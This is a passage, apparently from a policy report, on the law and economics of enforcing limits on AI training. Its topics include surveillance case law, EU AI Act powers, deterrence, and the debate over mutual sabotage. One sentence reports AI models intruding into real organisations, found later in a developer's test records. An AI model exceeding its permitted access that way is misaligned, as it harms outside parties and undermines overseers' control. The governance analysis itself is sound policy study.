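In 1978, after Dow Chemical refused a second inspection of its plant in Michigan, the Environmental Protection Agency hired an aerial photographer. Some of the pictures, when enlarged, showed pipes and wires. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that taking the photographs was not a search, because the plane was in public airspace and a large industrial site doesn't have the privacy of a home. But it added that the government might need a warrant to use advanced equipment that the public cannot generally buy, such as satellites.

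Anyone can now buy satellite images, so the Court's satellite example is now a weak argument against ordinary photographs of a data centre's roof and cooling towers. A spy satellite with a much sharper camera would be closer to what the Court had in mind. Constant observation may also differ legally from an occasional picture. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme in which planes photographed most of the city every second during daylight, because the police could use the pictures to follow individuals. A camera over a data centre would raise the same objection if inspectors used it to follow engineers home.

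The rule on thermal imaging is clearer for homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a federal agent used a thermal imager on a house in Oregon and found that part of it was unusually warm, because the owner was growing marijuana under strong lamps. The Court held by five votes to four that using a device "not in general public use" to learn what is happening inside a home is a search, even if the image is crude and reveals nothing intimate.

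Under *Kyllo*, an inspector would need a warrant before using a thermal camera to look for a small cluster in somebody's garage. The camera would easily find 16 H100s, which at one kilowatt per chip use about 13 times as much power as an average American home. *Kyllo* does not settle whether a commercial data centre has the same protection, though *Dow Chemical* suggests that the government would have more freedom there.

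The best guide to how the law treats power-meter data is a case from Naperville, an Illinois city that runs its own electricity company. The city's smart meters recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. A group of residents sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court decided that collecting the data was a search because the data can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use. The court still allowed the collection because the city was using the data to run the grid and had no plans to prosecute anyone. It warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easy access to the data.

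The experimental meter that detects training from its one-second rhythm needs at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville's meters. A data centre has less privacy than a home, but this higher frequency would count against the regulator, as would the meter's sole purpose of catching violators. Attaching the meter could also be a search in itself. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that police had searched a suspect's car by fixing a tracking device to it, and clamping a sensor to an operator's power cable is a similar intrusion.

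| Method | Nearest ruling | Large data centre | Chips in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional photographs from a satellite or plane | *Dow Chemical* | Probably no warrant | Probably no warrant |
| Thermal imaging | *Kyllo* | Unsettled, probably no warrant | Warrant |
| Monthly electricity bills | *Miller* | Subpoena | Probably a subpoena |
| Government meter with two readings a second | *Naperville*, *Jones* | Consent, a warrant or a detailed inspection law | Warrant |

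### The lawsuits over the audit trail

None of those cases involved a permanent record of a whole industry. The closest test is a lawsuit over the Consolidated Audit Trail, the database of share orders. In April 2024, two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative research group, sued the SEC in Texas. They argue that recording everyone's trades without suspicion is an unreasonable search, that it exposes private choices about what to support, and that Congress never authorised it. The SEC (2024) again relied on the third-party doctrine, replying that it was only combining information that investors had voluntarily given to others.

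In October 2024, the judge refused to stop the database while the case went on. The *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2024) accepts that several of the investors' arguments have a "substantial likelihood of success", but does not analyse them one by one. The judge was more worried that switching the system off would lose the record of an enormous number of trades, because regulators had no backup.

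In July 2025, the judge paused the case until January 2026 while the SEC reviewed the database, though brokers had to keep reporting to it, according to National Law Review's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* (2025). A second pause followed, and in July 2026 the SEC asked for a third, to which the investors' lawyers objected in New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026). More than two years after suing, the investors still had no ruling on whether the database is constitutional.

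Opponents of the SEC's database of share orders now rely on *Chatrie*, which they say forbids indiscriminate digital surveillance. This overstates the ruling, because the Supreme Court decided only that a search had taken place. But the ruling weakens the SEC's main defence, because the government can no longer assume that people lose their privacy whenever a company holds their data. The majority was also troubled by a database in which officials can look up anyone's past whenever they like. In the SEC's favour, share orders reveal less about a person than their movements do, and the SEC's database no longer holds names. The SEC (2026) has asked the public how it should balance privacy and civil liberties against regulators' needs.

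The challenge that has succeeded so far was to the system's funding. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 order on how to fund it, but delayed the ruling's effect for 60 days, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2025). The trading firm Citadel Securities then demanded a $119 million refund, according to Law360's *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC* (2026).

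A record of AI computing jobs should be easier to defend than one covering ordinary investors, because it would mostly describe companies with thousands of chips, whose privacy claims are weaker. That advantage would shrink if the record included what millions of people typed into a chatbot. Congress could also authorise the record explicitly, which would avoid the argument that the regulator had claimed powers it was never given.

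### Making companies and people answer

Under the Fifth Amendment, people can refuse to answer questions if the answers might help convict them of a crime, but companies have no such right. An employee in charge of a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate her personally, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). A developer therefore can't use the Fifth Amendment to withhold its job logs, though an engineer can refuse to explain them if her explanation might incriminate her.

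The government can overcome an engineer's refusal to testify by granting her immunity. She must then testify, but prosecutors may not use her testimony, or anything it leads them to, against her. This would help prosecutors build a case against the executives who ordered a forbidden training run, but it can also ruin a later prosecution of the person who testified. Oliver North, an official involved in the Iran–Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987, and a court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial.

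The right against self-incrimination also limits what a law can make people declare. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), a federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a special tax. Gambling was illegal in almost every state, and the tax office shared the register with prosecutors, so registering amounted to a confession. The Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler who relied on the Fifth Amendment as his reason for not registering.

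A rule requiring individuals to declare their forbidden training runs would have the same flaw. Requiring everyone with more than 16 chips to register them is much safer, because most of the people covered would be doing nothing illegal. This is another reason to regulate hardware as well as training.

### Agency fines and juries

Many American regulators used to bring cases before judges who worked for the same agency. The SEC fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud this way. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to a jury, because the Seventh Amendment protects jury trials in cases like those that courts heard in the eighteenth century, which included fraud cases.

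In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace-safety rules. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case and did not overrule it. Training a model with too much compute also has no equivalent in eighteenth-century law, so an AI regulator might be able to fine a company for an undeclared training run without a jury, but need a jury to punish it for deceiving investors or the government about one.

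A cautious regulator would plan to prove everything in court, where it would have to explain chip utilisation and number formats to jurors who may never have heard of either. This is another reason to prefer simple rules whose violations a jury can understand, such as keeping a warehouse full of unregistered chips.

### Trade secrets

AI companies will object that inspectors could reveal their code and methods. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and the agency could disclose some of the data or use it when considering competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them.

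The outcome depended on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing that data could be a taking that required compensation. After 1978, the law set out in advance how the agency might use companies' data, so using data that Monsanto submitted under those terms was not a taking. The Court also said that a company whose data was taken should normally sue for compensation rather than try to stop the programme.

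A regulator can therefore demand a developer's secrets, but it should say beforehand who will see them. This matters most for the draft treaty, under which Chinese inspectors would look at American companies' code. An American company that had given its code to the government under a promise of secrecy would have a strong claim for compensation if the inspectors then saw it, and the methods behind a frontier model could be worth billions.

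Warning companies in advance that they must disclose trade secrets may not make the requirement lawful if they have no real choice. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. The companies knew about the rule, but the court held that the state could not make them give up their recipes as a condition of selling a legal product. A law that required the regulator to keep the secrets confidential would be easier to defend.

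### Whether research is speech

American courts have often treated computer code as speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government may still restrict what code does. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from distributing a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was partly speech but thought the order was aimed at what the program did to DVDs.

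The case for limiting training runs rests on the distinction between conduct and speech. Running 10,000 chips for three months is a physical activity, like running a reactor, and a FLOP limit applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on political speeches. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. It held that the government can restrict conduct that carries a message if it has an important reason unrelated to the message and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing a catastrophe would qualify as an important reason, provided the government could show that the danger was real.

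A ban on research is harder to defend because it singles out particular subjects, so an official would have to read a paper to know whether the ban covered it. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to rules like this, meaning the government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive method that works. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and spreading information counts as speech.

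Supporters of a ban have some precedents. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as how to petition the United Nations. But that case concerned work with specific foreign groups, whereas an AI ban would stop researchers from publishing to anyone. In 1979, a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

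Courts would probably uphold a limit on large training runs and strike down a ban on publishing or teaching AI methods, at least for methods that are already widely known. The outcome is less clear for a ban on running small experiments in private. The government could argue that such an experiment is conduct rather than speech, and the researcher could respond that it produces only knowledge. The Supreme Court has never clearly said whether there is a constitutional right to do research.

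A criminal law must also be clear about what it forbids. The Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence could be too vague, because a developer might not know before training whether a model would meet it. A fixed FLOP threshold avoids this problem.

Companies could also object to publishing reports about themselves, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. Figures on chip use are much less controversial, so a requirement to publish them would be easier to defend in court, and a requirement to report them confidentially to a regulator would be easier still.

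### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. When it requests information, it has to state the legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order an evaluation to investigate serious risks, especially after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers.

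To evaluate a model, the European Commission can require access through the customer interface or other technical means, and it can ask for the source code. It can then tell the developer to comply, reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Developers who refuse access risk a fine. No American regulator has a comparable general power over AI models.

The Commission is known to have used only the mildest of these powers so far, in the requests for information described earlier. These requests will test whether developers answer honestly, but not whether the Commission could find a model nobody had told it about.

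The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't let the European Commission enter a developer's offices or data centres, although the Commission's antitrust officials can search companies' offices without warning. The Act also excludes military uses, and models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. A developer who trained a powerful model in secret and never released it might therefore have no obligations to the Commission under the Act.

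EU law also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, personal data, property and scientific research. Companies have a narrow right to silence. In *Orkem* (1989), an antitrust case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company provide facts and documents but can't make it admit that it broke the law. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the same court gave individuals a broader right to silence in market-abuse investigations that could lead to punishment. An engineer might have similar protection in an AI case.

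European courts have ruled on recording without suspicion, a question the Texas court has avoided. A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications, but not their content, for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 because it covered practically the whole population with too few safeguards. A duty to store everyone's chatbot conversations would probably fail for the same reasons. A log of large computing jobs would affect far fewer people and reveal much less about them.

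### Across borders

A warrant is valid only in the country whose court issued it. American inspectors can't enter a data centre in Shanghai without China's consent, however strong their evidence. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country's police would therefore search for chips at home. Because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's police, the treaty also provides for independent checks by each side.

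A country can withdraw its consent to inspection. In early 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. The agency had the legal right to ask, but it had no means of carrying out the inspection when North Korea refused. North Korea also announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision but left in 2003.

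Economic pressure sometimes works better. For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors check the auditors of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued, and by the end of 2022 the inspectors had full access. Access to advanced chips could provide similar leverage if the other country valued American chips more than secrecy.

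Investigators can also ask a foreign government for evidence, but such requests often take many months. A 2018 American law lets courts order American cloud providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. But China's Data Security Law requires companies to get official permission before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police. A provider with servers in both countries might therefore be unable to obey both laws.

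Intelligence agencies are less restricted abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. The American government can therefore monitor a foreign data centre in ways that would require a warrant at home. Some arms treaties protect such monitoring. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other "national technical means" of verification.

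Foreign inspectors in the United States would have to respect the Constitution. Congress addressed this in the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an owner refuses an international inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI treaty had the same exception, either side could keep inspectors out of the data centres that the other most wanted to see.

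## Penalties, the chance of being caught, and deterrence

A regulator that inspects a data centre and proves a violation will usually do so after the training run has finished. A ban therefore has to work mainly by deterring developers who are still deciding whether to break it. Their decision depends on what they could gain and on how likely and severe they expect punishment to be.

### Becker's condition

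The economist Gary Becker said he began thinking about crime in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's exam and had to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the cost of parking legally against the risk of a ticket and chose the street. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he applied the same reasoning to offenders in general. In its simplest form, a violation isn't worth committing if:

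chance of punishment × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a forbidden training run and thinks it has a 30% chance of being punished. The penalty then has to satisfy:

penalty > $1 billion ÷ 0.3 ≈ $3.3 billion

This assumes that the developer keeps the $1 billion even if it is punished, and that it cares only about the average result. A 30% chance of punishment is not especially pessimistic. A regulator has to notice the run, prove the violation and defend the fine on appeal. If it succeeds at these steps 60%, 70% and 70% of the time, it punishes only 29% of violators.

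Delay makes the necessary penalty larger. If the developer paid the fine five years later and could earn 10% a year on the money until then, the fine would have to be about $5.4 billion.

### What current fines could deter

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, less than half the fine needed in the example. The table compares this with other maximum fines for the same company.

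| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | $1.5 billion (3%) | 67% |
| EU AI Act, banned practices such as social scoring | $3.5 billion (7%) | 29% |
| EU competition law | $5 billion (10%) | 20% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Impossible with fewer than 1,000 violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Impossible with only a few violations |

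If the EU ever banned some training runs, it could deter this one by putting it in the same penalty class as social scoring, but the Commission would have to impose the maximum penalty, and even that would be barely enough.

Current laws mostly punish smaller offences, such as skipping an evaluation. If skipping one saves a company $10 million, the European fine is large enough to deter the company even if the chance of punishment is only 1%. A single $1 million fine under SB 53 would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

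Turnover is also a poor guide to what a developer might gain. Investors valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released a product. For a company with no sales, the maximum European fine would be €15 million.

### How much financial crime goes unpunished

There are no figures for how many AI developers get away with violations, because there have been too few rules to violate. Researchers have estimated this for financial crime, but the estimates are difficult to make because nobody has a list of the crimes that went unnoticed.

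*How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much fraud goes undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, so its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Suppose this scrutiny reveals fraud at 10% of these companies, but normal scrutiny reveals it at only about 3% of similar companies that kept their auditors. If both groups were equally likely to commit fraud, normal scrutiny misses about two-thirds of frauds. The study's results are similar. It estimates that only a third of frauds come to light, and that about 10% of large American public companies are committing securities fraud in any year.

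The true share could be lower, because the new auditors probably missed some frauds too. It could be higher if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, though the study found little sign of this.

Estimates for insider trading are similar. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How Much Insider Trading Really Happens in Stock Markets?*, used data on American prosecutions to model separately what makes insider trading likely and what makes its prosecution likely. They estimate that insider trading happens before about one in five takeovers, and that at most a quarter of all insider trading is prosecuted.

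Another approach is to count suspicious trades. Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements*, examined 1,859 American takeovers. They found unusual buying of options before about 25% of them, while the SEC brought cases over about 8%. The SEC therefore acted on about a third of the illegal cases if all the unusual buying was illegal, and almost two-thirds if only half was.

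A 30% chance of punishment is therefore a reasonable starting point for a system with decades of experience and an enormous record of trades. A new AI regulator might do worse at first, though it might do better against very large training runs, since few companies can carry them out.

### Passing a law and enforcing it

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, studied 103 countries with stock markets. By the end of 1998, 87 of them had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Investors who fear insider trading demand a higher return on shares, so the researchers used that return, the "cost of equity", to judge whether the laws worked. The cost of equity did not change when a country passed a law, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

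This is indirect evidence, since a country that starts prosecuting insiders may be improving its markets in other ways. A later paper by the same researchers, *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (2009), found that an unenforced law could make matters worse. Their explanation is that honest traders obey the law, which leaves more profit for those who break it.

An unenforced ban on AI training could stop cautious developers and leave a reckless one with less competition. But a developer that races only because it expects a rival to finish first has less reason to cheat if it believes the rival would be caught. Scher and colleagues describe the current race as this kind of collective-action problem.

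### Certainty and severity

If deterrence depends only on the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, a guaranteed $1 billion fine deters as much as a 1% chance of a $100 billion fine. The second option looks much cheaper for the government, which could raise the fine and dismiss most of its inspectors. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its size.

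*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviews decades of studies and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than longer sentences do. Most of those studies concern policing and prison, so their findings may not apply to companies that weigh risks with legal and financial advice.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on a random sample of about 40,000 people. Some received a letter saying that they would certainly be audited, some a letter giving a 50% chance of an audit, and others no letter. The letters made people declare more income, and the letter saying an audit was certain had the larger effect.

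The audits also showed that the same people hid almost none of the income that employers and banks had already reported, but about 40% of the income that no one else could report, apparently because they knew which income the authority could check. For AI, this suggests that a second set of records, such as a cloud provider's, may deter violations more than a larger fine would. Very high fines would also encourage providers to report every customer, as banks do.

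### Penalties other than fines

**Surrender of gains.** If a violator also loses what it earned, the fine can be smaller. In the example, the developer has a 70% chance of keeping $1 billion, so the fine only has to exceed:

(0.7 × $1 billion) ÷ 0.3 ≈ $2.3 billion

A court would have to work out how much of a company's profit came from the forbidden model, which is hard if the company has been using the model for its own research.

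**Deleting the model** avoids that calculation. In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. But an inspector cannot easily prove that no copy of the weights survives. A developer's staff would also remember what they had learned, and the developer might already have trained a smaller model on the prohibited model's outputs.

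**Losing chips** would hurt a developer more than most fines. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council, led by the United States and China, could make a violating state give up AI hardware or accept more monitoring. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that buyers whose chips go missing could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on further shipments. If the law required developers to hold a licence, a regulator could withdraw it.

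However, penalties that destroy a company are hard to use. Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, and most of them had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. A government that depended on an AI developer for military or public services would be even more reluctant to impose such a penalty.

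**Personal liability** punishes the people who make the decision. Prison sentences do this more reliably than fines, which a company can reimburse. Since 2002, the heads of American public companies have had to certify their companies' accounts, and wilfully certifying false ones carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. A similar rule for compute reports would give chief executives a reason to question their staff closely before signing.

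The law can also punish executives who merely failed to prevent a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food contaminated by rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the problem to others. He was fined $250. Courts would probably be less willing to allow prison sentences on this basis.

The draft treaty would require every state to penalise restricted research severely enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues cite imprisonment under the American nuclear secrecy law of 1946 as a precedent. They also suggest that states could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. MIRI adds that researchers should face arrest even if they move to a country outside the treaty. That could stop some from leaving, but it would also give those already abroad a reason not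 to return.

### Leniency for those who confess

Competition authorities catch many price-fixing cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. In 1993, the US Justice Department made this immunity automatic for a company that came forward before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

Companies that reveal a cartel can avoid very large fines. In 2016, the European Commission fined four truck makers a total of €2.93 billion for fixing prices. A fifth, MAN, paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, which saved it about €1.2 billion.

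Leniency may also prevent cartels from forming, because each member knows that the others could confess. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that the number of cartels uncovered in the United States rose just after the 1993 change and then fell below its earlier level. This pattern is consistent with authorities first catching more cartels and companies then forming fewer.

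A company may carry out a secret training run without a partner who could betray it, but it might still depend on a cloud provider, a chip dealer or a data supplier. Immunity for the first to confess would give each of them a reason to come forward before the others. This would complement the whistleblower rewards described earlier, which people can receive without having broken any law.

A milder form of leniency would help with accidents. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions into real organisations by searching its own test records. Companies would have less reason to search if regulators punished reported accidents as harshly as hidden ones.

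### Where the calculation breaks down

Becker's approach treats a penalty as a price. If the penalty equals the harm, an offender who still thinks the violation is worthwhile can commit it and pay. This makes sense for parking violations, because the city can spend the money on something useful, but not for a model that could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. MIRI points out that a company racing towards superintelligence expects huge profits if it succeeds but would not have to pay for a catastrophe.

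Superintelligence may also be too valuable for any fine to deter developers from pursuing it. A developer that values it at $1 trillion and sees a 30% chance of punishment would be deterred only by a penalty above about $3.3 trillion, and few companies are worth that much.

A company cannot pay more than it has. If its assets are worth $2 billion, a fine of $3.3 billion deters it no more than a fine of $2 billion, and the chance of punishment has to exceed 50% to outweigh a gain of $1 billion. A company close to bankruptcy is even harder to deter, because it has little left to lose and might see a forbidden run as its only hope. Regulators could require developers to hold insurance or deposit money beforehand, but this would mainly help against moderate violations that an insurer could afford to cover.

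Some potential offenders will not believe in the danger. Penalties can still deter them, just as a driver who thinks a speed limit is foolish can obey it to avoid a fine. But they lack the fear of catastrophe that would hold back other developers even without a law. A researcher who thinks superintelligence would cure every disease might even see breaking the ban as a duty, and threats of prison have often failed to stop people who felt morally bound to break the law.

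Deterrence depends on how likely developers think they are to be punished. An executive who believes his engineers are cleverer than the regulator's may assume a 5% chance of punishment when the true figure is 50%. Publicising successful cases would help correct such underestimates, but regulators can't do this until some cases have succeeded.

### Stopping a run before it finishes

A training run produces most of its value at the end, so a regulator that stops it early removes the gain. Suppose the chips and electricity cost $300 million, the finished model would earn $1 billion, and there is no fine. If the chance of being stopped is above 70%, the developer's average income would be less than $300 million, so the run is not worth attempting.

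A developer seeking a $1 trillion prize would still try despite a 90% chance of being stopped, because the expected gain would be about $100 billion. But nine out of ten attempts would fail. If the regulator instead punished 90% of violators after they had finished, all ten attempts could produce a dangerous model. Stopping training runs protects people even when the offender can't pay, doesn't believe in the danger or doesn't care about prison.

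But the developer could try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one finished model. The regulator would therefore also have to take away the chips.

Acting early also makes it cheaper to stop a developer by mistake. The developer can save the weights, pause for two days and continue. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 13,000 chips for two days costs about $1.2 million, which the government could repay if it was wrong. The cost would be much higher if the order also cut off customers who relied on the same chips, so operators would need a way to stop one job without shutting down the whole building.

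All this requires quick detection and decisions. The experimental power meter raised an alarm within a day for most disguised runs, though only in simulation. The draft treaty gives a state five days to explain suspicious activity and requires it to admit inspectors within 24 hours of an order. In those six days, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish five runs of 10^24 FLOP, while one with 1,000 would be halfway through its first.

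The accusing state could skip the request for an explanation, but a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so the rule as written would seem to let either block an inspection of its own sites.

### Punishing a state

No regulator can fine a government that runs a secret project. Other states can restrict its trade, freeze its assets or refuse visas to its officials, and the draft treaty would have them try such measures first. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty and offering access to supervised chips to countries that join.

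Sanctions have a mixed record. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) judged them at least partly successful in 34% of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Both counts leave out governments that gave in to a threat before anyone imposed sanctions, so they may understate the deterrent effect.

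Scher and colleagues consider North Korea the most worrying precedent. After leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued its programme under UN sanctions. Their draft would make leaving harder by requiring a state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably ignore this obligation as well.

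Denying chips to a state works even if the state isn't afraid of penalties, because its existing chips would gradually wear out and it couldn't replace them. Denial would do little against the United States or China, which already have large numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the chip factories, which they think could force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They rejected this option because people would lose the benefits of current AI, and accepted that a country might then break out of the treaty quickly.

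### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of deterrence. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every major power knows this, none has much reason to begin. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

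A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If these failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss these steps in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities.

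The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival finished its AI project. Wildeford also points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to this and other criticisms. The table gives the main points.

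| Condition | MIRI's doubt | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see when a state crosses the red line | AI takes over research gradually, and the last stage may be very fast | The last stage would probably take months or years |
| The red line is clear | "Destabilising" projects are hard to define | Fully automated AI research is one clear example, and some ambiguity can deter |
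| Sabotage can stop the project | The developer can restart from a saved copy | Data centres, company security and chip supplies are all vulnerable |
| The threat of attack is believable | Open strikes could lead to war | States will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival |
| The expected loss exceeds the prize | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance | Threats still make racing more expensive and can steer a rival towards safer methods |

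The last row is a version of Becker's problem. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion and a failed attempt wastes $100 billion. Sabotage alone then deters the attempt only if it has a greater than 91% chance of succeeding.

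MIRI doubts that sabotage is that reliable. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI mentions, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them, though MIRI admits the sample is small. A state could threaten broader attacks to compensate, but that would greatly increase the risk of war.

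### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects that deterrence by sabotage depends above all on each side knowing what the other is doing. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was about to build superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new method that needed far fewer. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had improved their algorithms.

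High stakes make these errors more dangerous. For example, if a government thought that ignoring a real bid for superintelligence would be 20 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it should attack whenever the chance that the bid is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. At that level of suspicion, about 95% of its attacks would hit harmless projects. The other side can do the same calculation, expect to be attacked by mistake, and may therefore strike first.

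Arnold also argues that a breakthrough could happen faster than spies can report it, and that there are too many laboratories to watch. Spies, like inspectors, may steal a rival's methods, which would speed up their own side's project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They would prefer states to agree on warnings and inspections in advance rather than improvise in a crisis. This is a fair answer to critics who assume that a world without MAIM would be peaceful, but it does not solve the detection problem. To reduce that problem, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on verification methods that are still being developed.

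They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept those inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. States could avoid this problem by starting with what they can already see, such as very large data centres, and then demanding more access.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two further problems with MAIM. It can deter the main governments only if they believe in it, and it would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find.

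MIRI would therefore draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Spies and satellites can observe both, and rivals would have more time to respond, but states would also have to give up some useful AI. The draft treaty follows this approach and keeps sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. A state that used them would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the Executive Council would review whether the attack had been necessary.

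Researchers at RAND have proposed relying less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the United States resilient enough to withstand AI-fuelled conflict, which would reduce the advantage of reaching AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. A government that expected to survive its rival's success would have less reason to attack on weak evidence. But this resilience would offer little protection if the rival lost control of its AI.
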